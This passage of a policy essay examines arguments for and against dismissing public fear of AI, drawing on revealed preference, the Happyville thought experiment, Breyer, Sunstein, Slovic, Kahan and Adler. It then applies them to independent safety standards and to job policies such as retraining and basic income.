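People who dismiss fear of AI can also have a financial interest in the technology. A critic who rejects every warning from an interested party must therefore reject their reassurances too. Fortune (2023) noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to deny risks from their products, whether or not the risks were real.

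### People use AI anyway

Another reply, common in conversation, is that people can't be very afraid of something they use every day. This relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements are.

Suppose 100 illustrators compete for the same clients. Each one who uses an image generator finishes more work and gains $10 a day, but the extra supply lowers prices, which costs each of the 100 illustrators 20 cents a day. Using the generator leaves an illustrator $9.80 a day better off, whatever the others do. If all 100 use it, each gains $10 a day but loses $20. Every illustrator therefore has good reason both to use the generator and to fear its effect on the trade.

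The same applies to the risk of extinction. If a woman who thinks AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity gave up her chatbot, she would lose a useful tool without noticeably reducing that chance. Some people also use AI because their employers require it.

Poll totals can't show how many people both use AI and fear it. In March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI to research something and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in daily life. These groups must overlap, but the overlap could be as small as 6% of adults.

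If a person's stated fear is about their own use of AI, using it anyway is evidence that they don't hold that fear. If a man says chatbots' medical answers are nearly always wrong, then follows them when he could easily have called a doctor, he probably doesn't believe what he said. His behaviour is weaker evidence if the doctor would have cost him a week's pay.

### People who know little about AI

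Andreessen begins his essay by explaining what AI is and is not, as if the fear came from a misunderstanding. If it did, people who know more should worry less, but surveys do not consistently show this. Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who said they knew hardly anything, while Pew's international survey found more concern among people with less education. AI researchers are more positive than the public overall, but no more positive about inaccurate information or bias.

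Feeling knowledgeable, having a degree and building AI systems are different things, so these results don't contradict one another. They also don't show how knowledge affects concern, because worried people may read more about AI, and enthusiastic people may be more likely to become researchers.

A better test is to take a specific fact that people get wrong and work out whether correcting it should raise or lower their fear. Someone who thinks human drivers are safer, as most Americans do, should be less afraid of riding in a Waymo after learning the cars' injury record on city streets, so it is fair to attribute that fear to ignorance. But the same record should make a taxi driver more afraid of losing his job.

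Correcting the public's other mistakes about AI would mostly increase concern, because people tend to underestimate its progress. Someone who learns that AI can already do a task she expected it to do in 2037 has more reason to worry about jobs and cybercrime, and more reason to hope for new medicines.

People who dismiss public fear as ignorance can be ignorant themselves. In 2023 Andreessen described AI as "controlled by people, like any other technology", but the incidents disclosed in October 2026 are exceptions.

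### Dismissals of public optimism

Opponents of AI use the same five arguments against people who are hopeful about it, saying that they have fallen for hype, that advertising has shaped their views, or that they don't know how the technology works.

Promises about technology have failed as often as warnings. Orben notes that early writing about the internet tended to be either utopian or dystopian. Both kinds of writer assumed that a technology affects everyone who uses it in the same way. Andreessen's 2023 claim that AI would "make everything we care about better" is similarly utopian, and people are right to discount it. But it doesn't follow that AI will disappoint. Its gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad surprised most forecasters.

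Companies can start cascades of hope as well as fear, and their claims about their own products deserve the same scrutiny as warnings from people who stand to gain. Some good news has support beyond the company's word. Insurers paid for the research that found fewer crashes among Waymo's cars, and anyone can use a computer to check a proof written in Lean without trusting the company whose model wrote it. A seller's promise that its tutoring program will transform schools has no such support until someone independent measures what the pupils learn.

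People can also welcome AI without using it. A retired man who has never used a chatbot may reasonably hope that AI will find a treatment for his granddaughter's illness, just as an illustrator who worries about AI may reasonably use an image generator.

Ignorance explains optimism about AI no better than it explains fear, since AI experts are more hopeful than the public. But it can still explain one person's optimism. Someone who is hopeful because her chatbot always sounds right may be making the same mistake as the people who trusted a faulty chatbot about film details, and she could find out by checking its answers.

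## How far should policymakers defer to public judgment?

An official may be convinced that a public fear is too strong, explain why as well as anyone could, and find that people are still afraid. She then has to decide whether their fear should count in policy. *Deference* means adopting another party's judgment because it is theirs, not because one has checked the reasons. An official who backs a safety rule because the evidence persuades her isn't deferring to the millions of people who also back it, but she is deferring if their support would have been enough without the evidence.

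### A town that fears its water

To isolate this problem, the economist Paul Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine directing environmental protection for a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may explain the town's above-average cancer rate, and each of them would truly pay $1,000 a year to get rid of it. But the world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance at much higher doses than the residents receive and found no sign that it causes cancer. They can't prove it harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation that it is. The director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust every government official and are still frightened.

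Portney asked whether the director should credit a system that removes the substance with a yearly benefit of $1,000,000, nothing, or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which gives $1,000,000. The assessors' findings give zero, because the system would prevent no cancers.

He then changed the story so that a company has polluted the water, the $1,000 figure comes from a survey, and someone has sued. Would a reader who answered $1,000,000 also make the company pay that much a year in damages? A person can believe that the residents are free to buy peace of mind with their own money and still object to charging someone else for a harm that ten experts can't find. Rules on AI resemble the lawsuit more than the original story, because companies and their customers would pay much of the cost, and many of those customers aren't worried.

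*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two kinds of director in a town whose citizens are pessimistic about the safety of their water. A populist director maximises welfare as the citizens see it, and so may clean up the water. A paternalistic director relies on his own belief that the water is safe, but he may also clean it up because he has to take account of how frightened people behave.

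Suppose each resident avoids the tap and spends $300 a year on bottled water. The paternalist thinks this does nothing for their health, so he counts the town's $300,000 a year as waste. If a treatment plant costs $200,000 a year and brings everyone back to the tap, the town is $100,000 a year better off by his reckoning, even though the plant prevents no cancers. If the plant costs $400,000, he will refuse to build it, but the populist will still go ahead because the residents value it at $1,000,000. The paternalist's case also depends on the residents trusting the treated water. Since they distrust all officials, it would help to have someone they trust test it.

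People who underestimate a risk behave differently because of that mistake, just as people who overestimate it do. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* shows that in many situations the best policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a patient who distrusts a good diagnostic program ignores its correct advice, and a patient who trusts it too much follows its mistakes. Both benefit less from the program than they could, so a regulator has less reason to promote it until patients learn to use it better.

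Experts' figures can also miss a danger because people change their behaviour to avoid it. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013) describes a dispute between a British local authority, which measured the danger of roads in deaths per vehicle-kilometre, and residents, who saw the danger differently but struggled to express their view except in long debates. The geographer John Adams, whose work the paper cites, argued that a road can have few accidents because it is so dangerous that parents won't let their children cross it. An authority that looked only at the accident record would call those parents irrational, even though their caution is part of the reason there are so few accidents.

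### Leaving it to insulated experts

The best argument for setting public fear aside is that money spent on a small danger can't be spent on a large one. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, described a legal fight over spending $9.3 million on the last stage of cleaning a waste dump in New Hampshire. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised that to 245 days. The site was a swamp, so no children played there.

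Breyer blamed a cycle in which an alarmed public pressed Congress, Congress wrote rigid laws, and the regulators' handling of uncertain science alarmed the public further. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, shielded from politics, who could compare dangers across agencies and shift effort towards the larger ones.

Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He favors cost-benefit analysis, in which experts estimate how likely a harm is and infer from people's choices how much they mind it. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for $1,000 more in annual pay, the group receives $10 million a year for an average of one extra death. Analysts therefore value each death that a rule prevents at $10 million. By that measure,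 the work at Breyer's swamp would have been worthwhile only if it had at least a 93% chance of saving a life.

One objection is that this method leaves out some of the values it is meant to respect. A roofer may find a risk she accepts for higher pay more tolerable than an equal risk that a company imposes on her family. Some survey respondents object to putting a price on safety and answer with zero or an absurdly large sum, which analysts usually discard.

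Experts can also be wrong in systematic ways. The Mercatus Center's *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators* warns that regulators can favour results that appear while they are in office and overestimate the chance of a disaster that has happened recently. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that experts have the same biases as everyone else, but argues that public pressure is unlikely to correct them. People with no experience of an unlikely disaster may ignore it, and politicians act mainly on what the public attends to. The paper quotes the judge Richard Posner, who thought that politicians with limited terms give such disasters little weight because they will probably have left office before one happens.

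Deferring to the public can mean taking too little care. A government that adopted the American public's 35% estimate of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 would prepare less than one that adopted the experts' 62%.

### A wider idea of risk

Paul Slovic's research supports considering more than deaths when setting policy. If lay people count consent, control and fairness as part of a risk, an official who counts only deaths leaves out something real, even if the count is accurate. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods for analysing decisions, lists unequally distributed risks and risks that increase over time among the things people dread. Both descriptions fit AI, since an illustrator may lose her income to a product that enriches someone else, and the systems are growing more powerful.

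The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette developed the ethical side of this argument in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). When the evidence is uncertain, a government may mistakenly accept a dangerous technology, which harms the people exposed to it, or mistakenly reject a safe one, which costs its makers money. She argued that governments should take more care to avoid the first mistake, because the public needs protection more than producers do and often hasn't agreed to the danger.

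Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish whether they kill people less often than human drivers do. Whether they can stay on the road in the meantime therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. They would have to wait if the company must prove they are safe, but could keep driving if critics must prove they are dangerous. Statisticians can calculate what the mileage shows under either rule, but their calculations can't determine which rule to use.

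The main objection to deference is that the public's wider idea of risk includes qualities that deserve no weight. People dread what is new, so a government that fully followed their dread would scrutinise a new diagnostic program that misses 8% of cancers and ignore the familiar doctors who miss 10%. Rejecting a safe technology hurts its makers and also the patients who would have received a treatment a year earlier and did not consent to the delay.

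### Whose way of life the law favours

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, disputes his account of why people fear things. It argues that Sunstein treats the ordinary citizen as an "irrational weigher", who tries to weigh costs and benefits but makes mistakes. The review proposes a "cultural evaluator" instead, who judges a danger partly by what permitting or restricting it would mean for the kind of society she wants. A man who prizes self-reliance may see a gun as protection, while a neighbour who prizes solidarity sees the same gun as a threat. If fears express such ideals, experts who overrule them not only correct mistakes but also separate the law from citizens' idea of a good society.

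Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, argued that cultural cognition is a product of *bounded rationality* (the limits on people's ability to reason), not an alternative to it, and that social influence is one of its causes. People can also "misfear" by neglecting serious dangers. Kahan later recalled on the Cultural Cognition website that Sunstein had answered the charge of being undemocratic by saying that officials must not neglect people's values but may ignore their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that worldviews also shape experts' assessments, and that anyone committed to democracy can't simply dismiss popular perceptions as faulty reasoning.

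Sunstein has the better argument about beliefs that evidence can check. Whether a gun law reduces crime doesn't depend on anyone's ideals, and a false belief about it isn't a value just because it came from loyalty to a group. His opponents are more convincing about what people want done. Someone who opposes nuclear power and expects an accident to kill 100,000 people might drop her opposition if she accepted a much lower figure. But if she still opposed it because she doesn't want her town to depend on a few large companies, an official who overruled her would be overruling a value.

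To tell these cases apart, officials need to know what people would want if they had the facts right, which is harder to establish than whether they have a fact wrong. Deliberative forums come closest to showing this, although participants in those on AI have mostly been asked about rules. Cost-benefit analysis gives only a rough estimate of what people would want.

The main objection to treating risk disputes as disputes over values is that if the law openly takes sides between ways of life, the losing group learns that the state disapproves of them. Two groups that can't stand each other's view of guns may both accept a decision based on costs and lives saved. Kahan and colleagues themselves called this objection perhaps the best defence of Sunstein's programme.

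### Counting fear as a harm

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, argued in *Fear Assessment* (2004) that regulators already count headaches and coughs as costs of pollution, so they should also count fear and anxiety, which make people's lives worse in the same way. Agencies would estimate how many people a hazard frightens, how badly and for how long, then put a price on that fear using their methods for minor illnesses. The director of Happyville could use this approach without pretending that the water causes cancer.

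In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, Johansson-Stenman (2008) models public policy when people's well-being depends on both real and perceived risk. Perceived risk matters because fear is unpleasant and because beliefs guide behaviour. Governments therefore also have a reason to correct behaviour when people fear too little, for example by taxing fatty food.

When a fear is widespread, even a small value per person adds up to a large sum. About 100 million American adults are very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If each of them valued relief from that worry at only $10 a year, a policy that removed the worry would be worth $1 billion a year.

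Under this way of counting, a campaigner could strengthen the case for the rule he wanted by frightening another million people, whether or not the danger was real. A government would also get the same credit for calming people with a lie as for making them safer. Adler's case is therefore strongest where the fear has persisted despite honest explanation, as it did in Happyville, and where the policy would not mislead anyone. To be consistent, officials would also have to count the comfort people take in hoping for a cure from AI, and their disappointment if a rule delays it.

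### Can experts settle the facts and the public the values?

In a popular compromise, experts would supply the probability of damage for the expected-loss rule, and the public would decide how bad the damage would be and how much it is willing to give up to avoid it. This works well for Waymo's injury record, where anyone can check the count, and in Happyville, where ten experts agree.

Experts often disagree about AI. Even LEAP's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 ranges from 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a safeguard costs a fiftieth of the damage it would prevent, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. An expert who expects slow progress would reject it, while one who expects rapid progress would accept it. A citizen who agrees with either expert has not made the kind of factual error that Sunstein's principle would let an official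 ignore. The official still has to choose which estimate to act on, and a reasonable choice depends on a value judgment about which mistake would be worse.

Some harms may also be irreversible, which changes the best decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Consider an AI system that has an 8% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Waiting a year for a test that would show whether it is dangerous reduces the gain from 10 to 8.

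| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't undo the harm (a loss of 100) | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 | 0.92 × 8 = 7.4 |
| The company can withdraw the system in time (a loss of 5) | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 8.8 | 0.92 × 8 = 7.4 |

Even when releasing an AI system now would be expected to do more good than harm, testing it first is much better if the harm would be permanent, but releasing it now is better if the company can withdraw it in time. A public that wants delay may therefore disagree with the experts only about whether anyone could reverse a mistake. That depends partly on the technology and partly on whether companies and governments would act in time, and AI researchers have no special expertise on the second question.

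The people who know most about an AI system often work for the company that sells it. Company experts also trusted the industry more than university experts did in Pew's survey, so policymakers who leave factual questions to experts still have to decide which group to rely on. An official can ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but a company may be the only party with access to its most powerful systems.

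Experts and the public may also see the facts differently. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American registered voters and AI experts judged 18 scenarios. Voters rated the risks as significantly more likely than experts did, the opposite of LEAP's result on major harm by 2050. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but would have much more impact. Voters tended to link AI misuse to political and economic harms, and those harms to catastrophe, whereas experts treated the likelihoods of these harms as more independent.

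Links between harms matter a great deal for planning. Suppose a major cyberattack and a banking collapse each have a 10% chance of happening this decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the attack would cause a collapse half the time, the chance of both is 5%. Whether one harm leads to another is a factual question, but it spans several specialities, and an expert on cyberattacks may know little about banks. The links voters draw might reflect general gloom, or they might be a fair guess about something that no single group of experts studies.

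Separating facts from values helps officials explain a decision. They can publish the range of expert estimates, say who made each one and who pays them, and state the probability at which they would act. Voters can then see whether they object to an estimate or to the threshold. But officials can't simply leave the facts to experts and the values to the public, because choosing a single number from the experts' range requires value judgments.

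### Independent safety standards

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. In the same survey, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% thought it very important. Respondents clearly supported the principle, but the question about standards didn't specify how much slower development would be, who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them. Officials can't use this poll to defer to the public on those details, because it didn't ask about them.

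Breyer and Sunstein would set the 86% aside and ask what the standards would achieve. A catastrophe by LEAP's definition would kill at least 34 million Americans if they died at the same rate as the rest of humanity. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $340 trillion. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, so the expected loss is $6.8 trillion. If the standards removed a tenth of the danger, they would be worth $680 billion, or about $28 billion a year until 2050. That annual value is about 4% of what four technology firms planned to spend in 2026. Under the experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress, it would be about $14 billion and $71 billion, respectively.

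This calculation is crude, because nobody knows whether standards would remove a tenth of the danger or none of it, and a value per life estimated from small risks at work may not apply to the death of millions. It also leaves out the losses from delay. If the standards delayed a medicine that would save 5,000 Americans a year by one year, the loss would be $50 billion. Even so, experts who ignored public opinion entirely could still recommend what the public wants, and some might want stricter rules than the public does.

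Officials who follow Slovic and Shrader-Frechette would reach the same recommendation more directly. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and an independent inspector would let them rely on someone else. The standards would also put the burden of proving safety on the companies. This reasoning would commit officials to letting workers and patients, as well as engineers, help decide what the standards cover, and the patients might ask for faster approval.

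For Kahan and his colleagues, the breadth of support matters most. If Republicans are about three in ten American adults, the 9% who object would make up about 30% of the party even if all of them were Republicans. The law would therefore not be a victory for one culture over another, at least for now. The details might still divide people, since those who favour markets may want private inspectors and those who favour collective action may want a government agency.

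Adler would also count relief from worry as a benefit of the standards, but only if they do provide it. Pollsters could check by asking the same people how worried they are before and after the standards take effect. A weak standard with a reassuring name could reduce worry as much as a strict one, so a government that counted only worry would have no reason to prefer the strict one.

### Retraining, guaranteed jobs and basic income

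Job policies allow a more direct comparison of expert and public views, because one survey asked both groups what they expected and wanted. Karger and colleagues found that 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers affected by AI. Support was 37.4% for a universal basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum, and 13.7% for a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The public supported targeted measures such as retraining, and also supported a universal basic income and a job guarantee.

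The public's median forecast for the labour force was about as mild as the economists', and the median person in both groups expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Exaggerated public fear is therefore a poor explanation for this difference. The typical member of the public wanted a stronger response to roughly the same future.

One reason could be that people want insurance. A family buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a worker who gives herself a 5% chance of losing her career to AI may want a guaranteed job for the same reason. Economists in secure university posts face less of this risk. Economists expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Someone can accept that forecast and still disagree with economists about how much the government should do to prevent it.

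People may also support a basic income because they haven't considered the cost. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the economy produces. Some of the support may also come from a habit of agreeing with pollsters, and people who back several policies may not have chosen among them. Officials should see how people answer a question that states the cost before treating this support as a settled value.

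Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how each of six policies would affect economic output and labour force participation, which helps to separate the two explanations. If people want a job guarantee because they think it would raise output, and economists have good evidence that output would fall, officials should rely on the economists. But if people accept that output would fall a little and want the guarantee anyway, economists have no special authority to refuse them.

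Economists have some evidence for targeted help. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. The study found that wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take worse-paid jobs, shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It doesn't show that retraining works. Economists also disagree widely about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, more than about how soon it will arrive, so an official who defers to them on the facts still has to decide which of them to believe.

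### What governments have said

President Trump has rejected the majority's wish for slower development. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, he opposes a slowdown because China would gain an advantage, and 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. His argument combines a forecast that China would overtake a slower United States with a judgment about how much that would matter, and neither part assumes that the public is irrational. Polling shows what the public thinks about the judgment. Slightly fewer than half of adults consider it highly important to compete with China, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control. The forecast needs evidence from people who study Chinese AI, which polls and a president's confidence can't provide.

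Governments differ in how much weight their general rules on risk give to public concern. Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. A White House office, which Sunstein ran from 2009 to 2012, reviews the results. British practice is closer to Slovic's view. In its 2005 guidance on managing risks to the public, the Treasury asked departments to assess people's concern, including their dread of a hazard and their trust in those who manage it, alongside the expected deaths and injuries.

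Neither approach binds legislators, who can pass a safety law because voters want one. Unlike regulators, they were elected partly to act on voters' priorities, which gives them another reason to follow public opinion. But voters can also remove them if a popular rule turns out badly, so they have reason to care whether the public's forecasts are right.

### When to defer more and when to defer less

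None of the four positions supports the same degree of deference on every question.

| Position | Reasons to defer more | Reasons to defer less |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated experts (Breyer, Sunstein) | The experts have no record on the question or profit from the answer, or the dispute is about how much people mind a harm | Researchers can count the outcomes, and independent experts agree |
| A wider idea of risk (Slovic, Shrader-Frechette) | People did not choose the danger, can't control it or get little of the benefit | People chose it for themselves, or fear it mainly because it is new |
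| Disputes over values (Kahan and colleagues) | People would want the same policy after learning the facts, and groups with different worldviews agree | People would change their minds if they knew the facts, or one group wants the law to condemn another's way of life |
| Fear as a harm (Adler) | The fear is severe and lasting, and an honest policy would relieve it cheaply | Accurate information would relieve it more cheaply, or acting on it would reward people who spread false alarms |

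An official can defer to someone on one question and not on another. A woman who is afraid of robotaxis can refuse to ride in one, and nobody needs to correct her first. If she asks her city to ban them because she overestimates how often they injure people, the ban could leave other passengers less safe. She may still have a good case for a ban if she wants to protect taxi drivers' jobs, because that case doesn't depend on the crash record.
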